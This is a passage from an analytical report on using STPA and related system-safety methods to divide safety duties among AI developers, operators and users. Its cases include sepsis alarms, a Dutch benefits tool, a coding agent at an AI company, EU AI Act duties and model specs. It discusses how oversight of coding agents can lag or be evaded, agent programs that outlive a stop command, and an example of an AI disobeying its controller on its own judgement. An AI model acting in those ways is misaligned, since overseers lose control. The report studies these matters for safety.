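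Another of the nine diagrams suggests why a reasonable prompt might produce no image. A team that builds an image generator into a public demo usually adds one filter for prompts and another for finished pictures. If the team reuses thresholds from an earlier product, the prompt filter may block legitimate requests. Rismani and colleagues also found that the product team in their model received no feedback from the picture filter, so the team might not notice if that filter was badly set.

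The filmmaker and the product team are in separate diagrams, though. None of the nine includes both the user of a running AI system and the team that sets its limits. Rismani and colleagues consider it a strength of PHASE that an analyst can trace a harm back to the data, the model or its use. But when the diagrams are separate, no arrow links a blocked prompt to a reused threshold, so the analyst has to work out the connection. A single control structure for developer, operator and user would show it, but would be larger and harder to read.

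PHASE also departs from the handbook in the sepsis case by listing as a hazard that the physician doesn't understand the warning system's output. Like a false belief written into a UCA, this settles on a cause too early and leads to a constraint that nobody can knowingly follow. If the hazard were "an infant with sepsis goes untreated," the analyst could look for other causes, such as a physician who understood the alarm but had no bed or nurse available.

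### When the AI system directs its user

The most useful finding about users comes from the sepsis case, where the physician's place in the control structure depends on whether the hospital requires physicians to use the warning system. The physician has two control actions, which are to order a blood culture and to diagnose the infant and prescribe antibiotics. If physicians may ignore the warning system, Rismani and colleagues treat its alarm as feedback and put the physician at the top. If physicians must use it, the warning system constrains their decisions, so it moves above the physician and its alarm becomes a third control action.

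Rismani and colleagues identified twelve UCAs across the three control actions. They fall into these groups:

| Control action | Missing | Unneeded or wrong | Badly timed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician orders a blood culture | An infant who needs the test doesn't get it | The physician orders it without need | The order comes too early or too late |
| Physician diagnoses and prescribes | An infant with sepsis gets no treatment | The physician treats because of a misread warning | Treatment starts too early or too late |
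| Warning system raises an alarm | No alarm when the risk is high | A false alarm, or too many alarms | The alarm comes late |

Errors in both directions can hurt the infant, because sepsis moves fast and unnecessary antibiotics have harmful side effects.

Whether the alarm is modeled as feedback or as a control action makes little difference to the search for dangers. As with the pharmacy assistant's answers, the analysis finds the danger either way. A false alarm appears in a loss scenario if the alarm is feedback, or as a UCA with its own constraint on the warning system if the alarm is a control action.

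The division of responsibilities changes much more. A physician who must act on every alarm no longer has the authority to withhold antibiotics, so the hospital can't count the physician's judgement as a safeguard against false alarms. The duty to prevent them moves to whoever sets the alarm threshold and whoever made the rule. The clinical diagram leaves out hospital management, although management would presumably impose the requirement and could lift it. An analyst who draws the warning system above the physician should also draw the people who gave it that authority.

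"Required to use" can also mean several things. A hospital might require physicians to read every alarm, to write down a reason for disagreeing with one, or to start treatment whenever one sounds. Only the last requirement takes the decision away from them completely, but the second makes disagreeing more work than agreeing.

A Dutch benefits tool may be a case of this kind. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) studies Avola, a program that applies written welfare rules to an applicant's data and recommends whether the applicant is eligible. In its public register of algorithms, the city stresses that a caseworker always makes the final decision. A participant from a civil society organisation pointed out that the register can't show the conditions in which caseworkers decide. They may be short of time, and if they disagree with Avola's recommendation,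 they may have to write a justification for quality assurance staff to check.

The caseworker formally controls Avola, but a caseworker with a long queue has a reason to agree with it, because only disagreement has to be justified. An analyst can model this by recording the demand for a justification as a control action of the municipality, without putting Avola at the top of the control structure. The municipality could offset the incentive to agree by having staff check a sample of the agreements too.

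Even an optional AI system can change how its user works. In one loss scenario from Rismani and colleagues, a physician takes the absence of an alarm as a sign that the risk is low and acts too late. In another, staff learn to ignore the system or switch it off because of frequent false alarms. A test of the model's accuracy would not reveal either problem, because both depend on what physicians come to expect from the model.

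### An engineer and a coding agent

Carlucci and colleagues modelled a user who has far more formal power over the AI system than a patient or a customer. Their user is a software engineer at a leading AI company who works with an AI coding agent, which writes code and runs commands on the company's computers. The company trains and deploys the model, so it is both developer and operator.

The control structure has three controllers. A safety and security team oversees the engineer and the agent, the engineer directs the agent, and the agent changes the company's code. Carlucci and colleagues are most concerned about the theft of the company's secrets and the loss of human control over its code and infrastructure.

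The engineer has three control actions: stopping a running copy of the agent, giving it commands by chat, and changing its permissions. Carlucci and colleagues list these UCAs for them:

| Control action | Not provided | Provided | Too early | Too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent | The agent no longer responds in the chat | The agent is working normally | Before it is clear that the agent has stopped responding | After it has refused several commands |
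| Give a chat command | The agent isn't doing the task as specified | The agent is working normally | Before the agent has finished processing | After it has completed the task wrongly |
| Change permissions | The agent has more access than the task needs | The permissions are already right | – | After the task is complete |

The engineer has 11 of the 22 UCAs in the analysis, the safety team has five, and the agent has six. Some of the agent's UCAs mirror the engineer's. For example, the agent may start writing code before it has the full specification, or continue after the engineer has cancelled the task.

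The list has two gaps. All the engineer's chat UCAs concern whether and when a command arrives, and none concerns a command that is itself dangerous or ambiguous. The engineer also has no control action for approving the agent's work, although Carlucci and colleagues assume that a person reviews code before it enters the shared codebase and approves unusual commands. They folded such checks into larger control loops to keep the model simple, but a study of users then lacks one of the most common decisions a user makes.

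The analysis is strongest on timing. Carlucci and colleagues single out the case in which the safety team orders the agent to stop after it has produced harmful output. The team may have recognised the danger in time but had to wait for permission, or the warning may have sat in a queue. In the published descriptions they used that include a figure, a person reviews a flagged session about 30 minutes after it ends. By then an automated pipeline may have passed the agent's code to other systems.

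An engineer's late command can fail in the same way. Revoking the agent's access achieves nothing if the task is complete, and it may achieve nothing even during the task if the agent still holds a login token issued before the change. Programs that the agent started may keep running after the engineer stops it.

Stopping the agent too soon can also be dangerous. If the engineer stops it after it deletes an old file but before it writes the replacement, the code is left in a worse state than either version. The Moscow airliner was in a similar position, with engine power applied and the reversers still locked.

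Carlucci and colleagues derive a constraint that if an agent works faster than its overseers can detect a problem and intervene, the system must slow the agent down or hold back its output until they catch up. A pharmacy that waits two hours before packing an order is using the same idea. Telling engineers to react faster would help very little, since an agent can take many actions while a person reads about one.

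Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to draft about 250 loss scenarios, checked them, and had another copy of the model group them into 35 general types. Several describe an engineer who trusts the agent because it has done well so far, lacks the knowledge to recognise bad code, or assumes that the safety team is watching. Carlucci and colleagues warn that the language model may have skewed which scenarios they considered, and offer the list as a set of candidates.

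### Drift without an unsafe action

Carlucci and colleagues also applied the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to look for dangers that build up without anyone giving a command that an analyst would record as unsafe. FRAM describes work as a set of activities whose results feed into one another. The analyst then asks what happens if several activities vary at once, each within its acceptable range.

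Their FRAM model has four main activities: the engineer sets a task, the agent writes code, reviewers and automated tests decide whether to accept it, and a monitoring team looks for trouble afterwards. Behind these stand the company's infrastructure and its policies. Carlucci and colleagues found four ways in which control could weaken:

- Policies may loosen everywhere at once. Engineers collect exceptions to the permission rules, the monitoring team drops alerts that never caught anything, and reviewers face more code in the same hours. Each change is reasonable, but all of them reduce the margin of safety.
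- A new model may arrive overnight while the monitoring still reflects what the old one could do.
- The agent's own code, tests and documentation may gradually become the standard against which reviewers and tests judge its later work.
- A reviewer may read the agent's explanation before or alongside its code, and end up confirming the explanation without judging the code independently.

The last one bears most directly on users. Carlucci and colleagues argue that it would affect even a careful reviewer with plenty of time, because the agent's account of the code shapes what the reviewer expects to find. No entry in a UCA table captures this well. "The reviewer accepts harmful code" is a UCA, but the habit of relying on the agent's explanation grows on the more common days when the reviewer reads it the same way and accepts good code.

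FRAM and STPA overlap more than this contrast suggests. The 35 types of loss scenario already include a controller who has come to trust the agent too much and one who has got used to warning signs. FRAM adds the connections between the roles. The same policies shape the work of the engineer, the agent, the reviewers and the monitors, so a change to those policies can weaken safeguards that an analyst had counted as independent.

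The four patterns are still hypotheses. FRAM practitioners normally observe how people actually work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only public documents about how AI companies say they work. The technique also assumes that people and machines are doing their best, so it doesn't cover an agent that deliberately evades its monitors. Carlucci and colleagues dropped two other patterns, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and the other because it amounted to ordinary software maintenance.

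### What smaller studies do with the user

de Troya and colleagues wrote a UCA for Avola's user in a form close to the handbook's: the caseworker approves an erroneous recommendation. In their scenario, Avola works from out-of-date records about a citizen. The caseworker believes that a program which merely applies the law can't be biased or wrong, so the citizen loses benefits they are entitled to.

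The municipality's feedback was also poor. Its assessment of Avola's effect on fundamental rights described errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". A caseworker deciding how carefully to check would have found no error rate there. The scenario is hypothetical. The eight participants came from the municipality's algorithm staff, ombudsman offices and civil society organisations, and none was a caseworker or an applicant.

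Doshi and colleagues adapted STPA to study AI systems that use other software. They treated the user as a stakeholder, whose values, such as privacy, they inverted into losses, and as a safeguard who confirms ambiguous or high-stakes actions. They went from losses to requirements without a control structure or a table of UCAs, so they never asked when a confirmation would be unsafe.

They modelled the calendar assistant in Alloy, a language for describing a system in logic, and had a program search every sequence of steps up to a certain length for a leak of private data. It found none when the rules were in place. But the model treats a user's confirmation as one of the steps that make sending the data acceptable, so the check can guarantee that the assistant asks first, but not that the user understands the question.

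Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, place a single human controller above a system that contains AI. They suggest this controller might be the staff of a company that provides an AI service. The model does not represent the company's customers separately, and it excludes people who set out to undermine control.

Several of the causes on their list could still apply to ordinary users. A controller may think more slowly than the AI system, overestimate its abilities and give it work it can't do, or depend on it so heavily that switching it off seems too disruptive. A small firm that has stopped keeping its own accounts because an AI assistant does them would have this kind of dependence.

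Barrett and colleagues also list a case in which the AI system disobeys a command because obeying would break a safety constraint. They treat this as a possible path to loss of control. A pharmacy assistant that refuses a dangerous order remains under control in STPA's sense, because the pharmacy chain wrote the rule behind the refusal and can change it. The AI system in Barrett and colleagues' example instead acts on its own judgement that the controller is wrong.

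### Collaboration and influence

STPA models every relationship as control in one direction and feedback in the other. Rismani and colleagues call this one of the method's limits, because people also decide things together and influence each other without giving orders.

In PHASE's diagrams, horizontal arrows represent collaboration, in which information passes between people who don't constrain each other. In the sepsis case, such an arrow connects the physicians to the data scientists they advised. The search for UCAs covers only control actions, however, so the physicians' advice gets no entry of its own, and an analyst who follows the steps strictly won't ask directly what happens if the advice is late or wrong. Rismani and colleagues identified part of this danger through the developers' actions. Some of their UCAs are decisions that developers make without clinicians' input, and the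 loss scenarios describe how this can produce a model that doctors can't interpret.

The storyboard case, by contrast, treats influence as control. One of its three control actions is "send a message", which concerns what the video conveys to its viewers. PHASE defines a control action as one that constrains behaviour, but viewers are free to ignore a video. Including the message let the analysts consider a video that spreads false information, but it also gives viewers the same place in the diagram as a pump that carries out a dosing command.

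The ombudsman staff in the Avola study, who mediate between citizens and the city, had a more basic doubt. They added less to the system map than the other groups did. One noted that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map. Another said that ombudsmen care more about how a decision affects a citizen than about how the system works.

For AI users, the objection is strongest when the user and the AI share the work. Someone drafting a speech with an AI assistant may change their mind about what to say because of a sentence it proposed. An analyst can record that sentence as feedback and the user's next instruction as a control action, but this treats the user's goal as fixed when it has just changed. The objection is weaker when a user approves a payment or a deletion, because the user is then giving a command with a definite effect.

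### Testing the method

A list of 22 UCAs doesn't show how many the analysts missed, how many another team would have listed, or whether acting on the list would prevent any harm. The AI systems in these studies were at the research stage, generic, or the subject of a hypothetical scenario, and no study followed a system to see whether the new constraints worked.

Case studies have some value as evidence because they show that the method is usable outside aviation and roughly how much time it takes. In the storyboard case, the lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each of the three analyses, in addition to the interviews and the workshop. A case study can also reveal a danger that nobody had described. Rismani and colleagues believe they were the first to identify that filters built around English words might affect how language itself changes.

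A test of whether STPA finds more than another method has to apply both to the same system. Rismani and colleagues did this for image generators, comparing STPA with failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). In FMEA, the analyst takes each component or step in turn and asks how it could fail and how serious the result would be. Harrington calls FMEA excellent at finding single failures that can bring down a whole system. Rismani and colleagues concluded that STPA was the more structured way to look for sources of harm, and that it covered causes such as how a company organises its work. They don't report how many sources of harm each method found. The same team used both methods, so it could carry over what it noticed with one to the other.

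Carlucci and colleagues also considered fault trees, FMEA and several similar techniques, but rejected them by argument without trying them on the coding agent. Barrett and colleagues did not compare STPA with other techniques either. They cite Simon Mylius's STPA study of an AI coding agent as evidence that the method can find causes that an unstructured analysis may miss, but add that no technique is guaranteed to find everything. The aviation evaluation by Thomas and Van Houdt reported what specialists thought of STPA, but specialists can approve of a method that overlooks hazards.

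A stronger test, which none of these AI studies ran, would give many analysts the same description of an AI system and equal time, and assign each of them a method at random. The organisers would know which accidents the system later had, but the analysts wouldn't. Judges who didn't know which method each analyst had used could then count how many of the accidents the analyst anticipated and how many entries in the analyst's list were mistaken.

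Rismani and colleagues recommend that several people with different backgrounds analyse the same system and compare their lists. The comparison can also give a rough estimate of how many unsafe control actions (UCAs) everyone missed. Suppose one team finds 40 UCAs, another finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's list. If it also found half of all UCAs, the total is about 60. Together the teams have found 50, so they both missed about 10.

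These figures are invented, and a real estimate made this way would probably be too low. The method assumes that every UCA is equally easy to find and that the teams work independently, but two teams with the same training will tend to miss the same UCAs.

The Avola study comes closest to measuring disagreement. After a 20-minute introduction to STPA, de Troya and colleagues asked six participants each to correct and extend the same preliminary map. Municipal staff added political bodies, people from civil society organisations added ways to complain and questions about the technology, and ombudsman staff added youth support organisations and counsellors. This suggests that the control structure depends a good deal on who draws it. But the participants were not trained analysts, and de Troya and colleagues merged the six maps before starting the hazard analysis, so nobody knows whether six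 separate analyses would have produced different UCAs.

Rismani and colleagues tried the PHASE guideline on students in a graduate course on AI ethics and presented it at workshops, and they used the feedback to improve its wording. They report no scores and had no comparison group, so the trial may show that students could follow the guideline, but it doesn't show that the guideline helped them find more hazards.

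Harrington tested the narrower claim that prompts based on human factors research help analysts explain why people act unsafely. An earlier study had analysed the same case, the US system for home laboratory tests. For one unsafe control action (UCA), her thesis presents the earlier study's scenarios separately from her own. Because both sets of scenarios concern the same system and UCA, this is a better comparison than most.

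Two other explanations remain for any scenarios Harrington added. A second look at the same UCA is likely to produce new ideas with or without prompts, so a fair test would need a group that took a second look without them. Her training may also account for the scenarios, since she has a degree in engineering psychology and the prompts are meant for engineers who lack training in human factors.

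## How laws and developers' rules divide duties among the parties

Companies that offer AI services already work under documents that divide duties among the parties. In Europe the main one is the EU AI Act of 2024. AI developers also publish rules for how their models should treat instructions, and they make operators and users accept usage policies. An analyst can read each duty as a responsibility in a control structure, but this is an interpretation, because none of these documents is an STPA analysis and their writers had other purposes too.

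They also use conflicting names for the parties:

| In this model | EU AI Act | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution for Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Operator | Deployer, and often provider of the finished AI system | Developer | Operator |
| User | A deployer's employee, or a private person with no role under the Act | User | User |

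OpenAI would call the pharmacy chain a "developer", and Anthropic would call it an "operator". The Act uses "operator" as a collective name for providers, deployers, importers and distributors.

### Providers, deployers and overseers in the EU AI Act

The Act puts most of its safety duties on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a welfare benefit. The provider is whoever develops the AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under their own name. The deployer is whoever uses it under their own authority. Four articles divide most of the work:

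| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Provider | Look for risks throughout the system's life and reduce them to an acceptable level |
| 13 | Provider | Give deployers instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its limits and the circumstances in which it may cause harm |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can monitor it, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system |
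| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, appoint competent overseers, monitor the system, and suspend its use if it may present a risk |

Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act require the provider to build the feedback and control actions that a human overseer needs. Article 26 requires the deployer to find a suitable overseer and give them the necessary training, authority and support. The overseer has no separate duty under these articles. If a caseworker approves a bad recommendation because nobody trained them, the deployer has broken Article 26.

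The Act's roles don't correspond exactly to developer, operator and user. The pharmacy chain offers its assistant under its own name, so it would be both provider and deployer. The model's developer would have separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose model. The customers would have no duties, because the definition of a deployer excludes people who use an AI system for personal, non-professional purposes.

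The high-risk duties might not apply to the pharmacy. An assistant that only takes repeat orders would probably fall outside the high-risk category. One that judges whether a customer can safely combine two medicines may count as a medical device, and the Act treats many of those as high-risk. The duties might not apply to Avola, the Dutch benefits program, either. Deciding on benefits is a high-risk use, but the Act isn't meant to cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, which is roughly how Avola works.

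The duties also start at different times. The Act's bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, and its duties for providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Under the original text, most high-risk duties, including those in the four articles above, start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and welfare, and until August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover. A company therefore can't rely on the 2026 date to tell whether the four articles bind it yet. The proposal left the division of these four duties between provider and deployer unchanged.

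### When the law expects users to go wrong

Providers have some power to decide what their AI system is for. Under the Act, the "intended purpose" is the use the provider describes in its instructions and marketing. The pharmacy chain could describe its assistant as a tool for repeat orders only, and then argue that a parent who asked it how much ibuprofen to give a child was misusing it.

The Act limits this argument through the idea of reasonably foreseeable misuse, which means use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Parents asking a pharmacy's assistant about their children is an obvious example. For a high-risk system, the provider must assess the risks of such misuse (Article 9), describe them to deployers (Article 13), and design human oversight with them in mind (Article 14).

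This rule isn't needed to cover many of the customer mistakes in the pharmacy example, because Article 9 also covers the risks of intended use. A customer who confirms the wrong strength is still using the assistant for its intended purpose. The rule matters more for deliberate misuse, such as lying to get extra sleeping tablets. These lies are foreseeable, and the definition has no exception for dishonesty.

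Article 9 also ranks the remedies. The provider must first remove or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible, then control the risks it can't remove, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. A pharmacy whose only safeguard was the words "check the strength carefully" beside the order button would have trouble defending that choice, because its ordering system can compare the order with the prescription.

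The law is less strict than STPA in one respect. Article 9 allows some remaining risk, and deciding what is "reasonably foreseeable" means judging what people are likely to do. An STPA analyst keeps an unsafe control action (UCA) on the list however unlikely it seems, but the provider's lawyers might remove it as too far-fetched to need a remedy.

### How OpenAI ranks instructions

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version on 29 October 2026, which organises its guidance around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec, sets boundaries and trains the models to respect them; operators direct their own applications within those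 boundaries; and users direct the model's work within both OpenAI's boundaries and the operator's application.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged. In the version of October 2025, OpenAI (2025) gave five levels of authority, from highest to lowest:

1. Root: rules in the Spec that nobody can override in a conversation.
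2. System: OpenAI's other rules, which it can vary by product or by the user's age, for example.
3. Developer: instructions from the operator.
4. User: instructions from the person using the service.
5. Guideline: defaults that give way even to hints from the context.

The Spec contains default rules at the developer and user levels, which the relevant parties can change by explicit instruction. Web pages, quoted documents and the output of other programs have no authority unless a higher-level instruction grants it.

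The ranking affects the standing approval that a pharmacy customer forgets to end, because that approval is an instruction from the user. The prescription record reaches the model as another program's output, so it gives the model information but can't override the approval. If the chain wants a changed prescription to stop the repeat orders, it has to instruct the model to stop them or have the ordering system compare orders with the prescription.

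Operators have broad latitude to restrict what users can do. OpenAI says it trusts the market to punish operators whose rules are too restrictive. In STPA terms, competition is then a control on operators, and the feedback is customers leaving. That feedback is slow and depends on customers noticing the restriction. But OpenAI acknowledges in the Spec that users may not know the operator's instructions exist, and that their goals may differ from the operator's. A customer who gets an unhelpful answer can't easily tell whether the pharmacy, the developer or the model's own limits caused it.

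Some protections apply whatever the operator wants. OpenAI's "red lines" for all uses of its models include commitments to protect people's privacy and not to allow manipulation. For its own products, such as ChatGPT, OpenAI also promises easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information and openness about the important rules behind a model's behaviour. It encourages operators to do the same but doesn't require it. So someone who asks ChatGPT about taking apixaban with ibuprofen has a promise from OpenAI that someone who asks a pharmacy's chatbot may not have, even if both use the same model.

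Mowshowitz reports that the October 2026 revision of the Model Spec moved the principle of controlling and communicating side effects from root to user level, so users with agents can explicitly override it. He relays an AI model's assessment that this changes little in practice, given what users could already do. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published before the revision, describes the principle as avoiding irreversible actions, keeping actions in proportion to the task, reducing bad surprises and preferring reversible steps.

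An office manager in a hurry might tell an AI assistant to stop worrying and clear a folder of invoices. To protect its invoices from such an instruction, a firm has to add its own rule at the operator level or remove the assistant's ability to delete files permanently.

The new text also covers users who are about to make a mistake. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, the model may point out overlooked consequences and help the user reflect, but it must not treat a decision it predicts the user would eventually make as one already made. This resembles correcting a false belief and leaving the choice to the user. If the pharmacy wants to stop a wrong order as well as question it, the pharmacy has to block the order itself.

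### How Anthropic ranks instructions

Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, Claude should generally trust Anthropic most, then operators, then users. It should treat an operator's instructions somewhat like those of a reasonably trusted employer, and a user like a reasonably trusted adult member of the public. An operator may limit Claude to certain tasks, change its default behaviour, or give users more freedom than usual, but not more than the operator has.

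The ranking is not strict, because users keep some protections that an operator can't remove. Whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should:

- tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't explain why, so that they can look for help elsewhere;
- give basic safety information or refer people to emergency services when life is at risk;
- never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks;
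- refuse to deceive users in ways that damage their interests, or to help with clearly illegal acts against them.

In the pharmacy example, the customer is going abroad and wants the next pack early, against the chain's instruction. Both companies rank the chain above the customer, so the assistant refuses. Under Anthropic's first protection, the customer at least learns that the assistant won't help, so they can phone the pharmacy instead. Neither ranking provides a pharmacist who could make an exception, so the chain, as the operator, has to provide one.

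Both documents also tend to treat restriction as safer. Anthropic tells Claude to be more wary of instructions that unlock unusual behaviour than of instructions to be more careful. In its 2025 text, OpenAI tells the model to default to inaction when two root-level rules conflict. These policies are sensible for requests about weapons, but at the pharmacy, doing nothing can leave a customer without tablets.

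Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as a set of rules of action, and the constitution as emphasizing character and virtue. An STPA analyst would probably find the rules easier to test. Neither text guarantees what a model will do. OpenAI writes that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, partly because training lags behind new versions and can't cover every situation. It adds that the Spec describes only the model, not other parts of the product such as monitoring and policy enforcement.

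### Usage policies and the duty to check

Usage policies are addressed to people. Some of their constraints forbid an activity, such as fraud, and others require a human check. OpenAI's October 2025 policies ban tailored medical or legal advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Anthropic's policies require a qualified professional to review certain kinds of advice, including healthcare advice, before it reaches consumers. These rules fall mainly on operators, who can hire a professional such as a pharmacist.

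OpenAI's December 2024 terms of use require users to evaluate output for accuracy before they use or share it. OpenAI can suspend an account for breaking its rules, but it usually can't see whether anyone has checked an answer.

The test of authority, control action, feedback and process model gives quite different results for four of the duties in these documents:

| Duty | Authority | Control action | Feedback | Process model |
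|---|---|---|---|---|
| A caseworker oversees a high-risk AI system (Articles 14 and 26) | The deployer must grant it | Disregard or reverse the output, if there is time | Whatever the provider's design shows | Depends on training |
| An operator monitors the system and suspends it if necessary (Article 26) | Yes | Switch the system off | Records, complaints and alerts | Out of date if the model changes without notice |
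| A user evaluates every answer for accuracy (OpenAI's terms) | Yes | Decide not to act on the answer | Often only the answer itself | Often missing, which is why they asked |
| The AI system limits side effects (Model Spec) | Yes, unless the user overrides it | Ask first, or choose a reversible step | Only the current interaction | Rarely includes the user's full situation |

The Act comes close to setting the same four conditions for the caseworker, but it is weak on time. Although Article 26 mentions "necessary support", it does not limit how many cases one person may oversee. A municipality could appoint a trained caseworker with full authority, give them three minutes per case, and appear to comply.

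The operator's duty is realistic, provided the developer announces changes to the model. The last two entries for the AI system follow from OpenAI's account. A model rarely has information about how the user will use its output or what safeguards exist elsewhere, so it may ask too often or rely on a safeguard that doesn't exist.

An accountant who asks for a formula can carry out the user's duty by testing the formula on last year's figures, but a customer who asks about ibuprofen cannot, for the same reasons that this assignment was unworkable in the pharmacy.

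### Powers without an owner

Carlucci and colleagues checked published documents more systematically to see how AI developers govern their own use of AI agents. They used Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), a related method for examining a system that so far exists only as a description. No developer publishes a complete description, so the researchers assembled one for a generic company from the safety frameworks and risk reports of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, California's law on frontier AI (SB 53) and the EU AI Act.

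They then checked each control loop for missing parts. They recorded a gap instead of guessing when the documents didn't specify who governs something. The resulting model has 15 controllers, six of them human roles, and they found about 50 points where the description was incomplete or inconsistent.

Four control actions had nobody named to carry them out:

- maintaining the policy on who may access what;
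- assessing catastrophic risks and writing quarterly summaries of them;
- pausing, restricting or rerouting an AI system;
- reporting incidents.

California law requires the risk assessments and the summaries, so Carlucci and colleagues argue that outsiders should be able to verify who is responsible for them.

The documents also name somebody who can expand the use of an AI system, by allowing temporary internal deployment before a full audit, but nobody with the matching power to restrict it. An analyst looking for unsafe control actions would therefore have no controller to name as the one that "does not restrict the AI system when its safeguards no longer match its abilities".

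The documents describe software that limits which commands an agent may run and sandboxes that limit what it can reach. A third gap is that they don't identify who writes these limits, or who would notice if small exceptions gradually loosened them.

These gaps are in the public record, and the study covers only AI that developers use internally. Its six human roles are a code reviewer, someone who approves commands, an audit team, an incident team, a senior safety officer and employees who report concerns. They do not include the agent's user, the engineer who gives it its task, although the same researchers' STPA analysis makes that engineer one of its three controllers. The documents the researchers used would cover an outside customer even less.

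### Does naming users as controllers blame them?

Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies the social effects of automation, gave the main objection a name in her 2019 article *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the system's reputation. One of her examples is the crash of Air France 447. A table that lists eleven UCAs under "user" could shift blame to users in the same way, especially if the company that built the system also wrote the table.

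Harrington quotes a similar complaint from the human factors researcher Mica Endsley, who calls people "the final dumping ground" for technology's problems. Harrington's example is the Boeing 737 MAX. Early accounts of its two crashes blamed technical failures and the pilots' inability to regain control. Later investigations also found causes in Boeing's safety culture and management decisions. Analysts had studied the aircraft's components, and the pilots had extensive training, but hardly anyone had analysed the managers who chose to fix a known design flaw with automation.

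System safety specialists reply that a constraint is a design requirement. "The customer must check the strength before confirming" describes what has to happen for the order to be safe, and the analyst then asks what the customer needs to do it. The customer may need a clearer screen, which is the pharmacy's job to provide. A UCA doesn't mention fault. Harrington would also extend the analysis upward to managers, so that it doesn't examine only the person nearest the accident.

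This is a good reply as long as the analyst also uses the constraints on users to derive constraints on the other parties. In the pharmacy, each of the twelve constraints on customers led to a constraint on the assistant, the ordering system or the chain. If the analyst had stopped after the customers' column, the analysis would have produced only a list of instructions for the public, which Elish's description would fit well.

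A contract term that requires users to check every answer looks like a controller constraint, but it doesn't oblige the company to give them a way to check. When a wrong answer hurts someone, the company can cite the term, and it then matters little that an engineer meant the constraint as a requirement for the screen.

Courts don't always accept this. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided by a British Columbia tribunal in 2024, the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada argued that he could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its website. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another, and ordered the airline to compensate him. The decision concerned a small claim and doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning resembles the test of feedback and process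 model, because the customer had no indication of which page to doubt.

Other legal rules do divide fault. The EU's new product liability directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, prevents companies from using contracts to exclude their liability to injured people, but it lets courts reduce compensation if the injured person was partly at fault. In 2025, a Florida jury divided responsibility for a fatal crash between Tesla and a driver who was using its Autopilot system. In such a case, a constraint written as a design requirement can become evidence of what the user should have done.

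An analysis that lists a user's possible errors can also become evidence against the company that wrote it. A pharmacy whose own analysis lists "customer confirms the wrong strength" can hardly argue that nobody could have foreseen that error. This gives injured users some protection, but it gives companies a reason to leave such errors out, which would make the analyses less useful to engineers.

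The system-safety reply holds for the analysis, but only partly for the documents people make from it. It is strongest when the user's constraint passes the four-part test and is kept together with the measures that make it achievable. If a pharmacy tells customers in its terms to check the strength, it could also commit in those terms to showing the previous strength on the screen and refusing any order that doesn't match the prescription.

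## Experiments on how well users supervise AI systems

A pharmacy that shows the old strength beside the new one still depends on customers to notice that the two differ. An analyst can use the four-part test to identify what customers would need to make that check, but researchers have to observe people attempting it to find out whether they would do it.

People in such experiments fail in three ways: they don't notice a fault, they misunderstand the evidence of it, or they notice it and let it through anyway. These failures need different remedies. A clearer warning, for example, does little for someone who already had doubts and went ahead.

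### What users tell an AI system and what they take from it

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) reports an experiment with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read one or two scenarios about someone with symptoms at home, chose a level of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they had considered. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's.

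The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, so it is possible to see where the information was lost:

| Stage | How often a relevant condition came up |
|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 91–99% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 66–73% |
| Participant's final answer | Under 35% |

Part of the loss came from the user's control action, which here is the message. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely. In 16, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the participant never mentioned any further symptoms.

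The rest of the loss came from interpretation. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, and 34% of the suggestions were correct. Of the conditions that participants then listed, 39% were correct, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the good suggestions.

The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming conditions correctly. For the choice of care, which matters more for safety, the groups did not differ significantly, and about 43% of all answers were right. The models alone were right in 56% of cases, so some of these errors were not the users' fault. Two participants described almost the same symptoms of a bleed around the brain. The model correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

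In the pharmacy, customers are responsible for mentioning medicines they get elsewhere. These results support a matching constraint that the AI system must ask for the facts it needs before it answers. Telling customers to "give full details" would help only those who know which details matter. Bean and colleagues point out that doctors interview patients for the same reason.

The results also support a constraint that the operator must test the service with real people. Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with language models playing the patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and their scores did not predict which scenarios real people found difficult.

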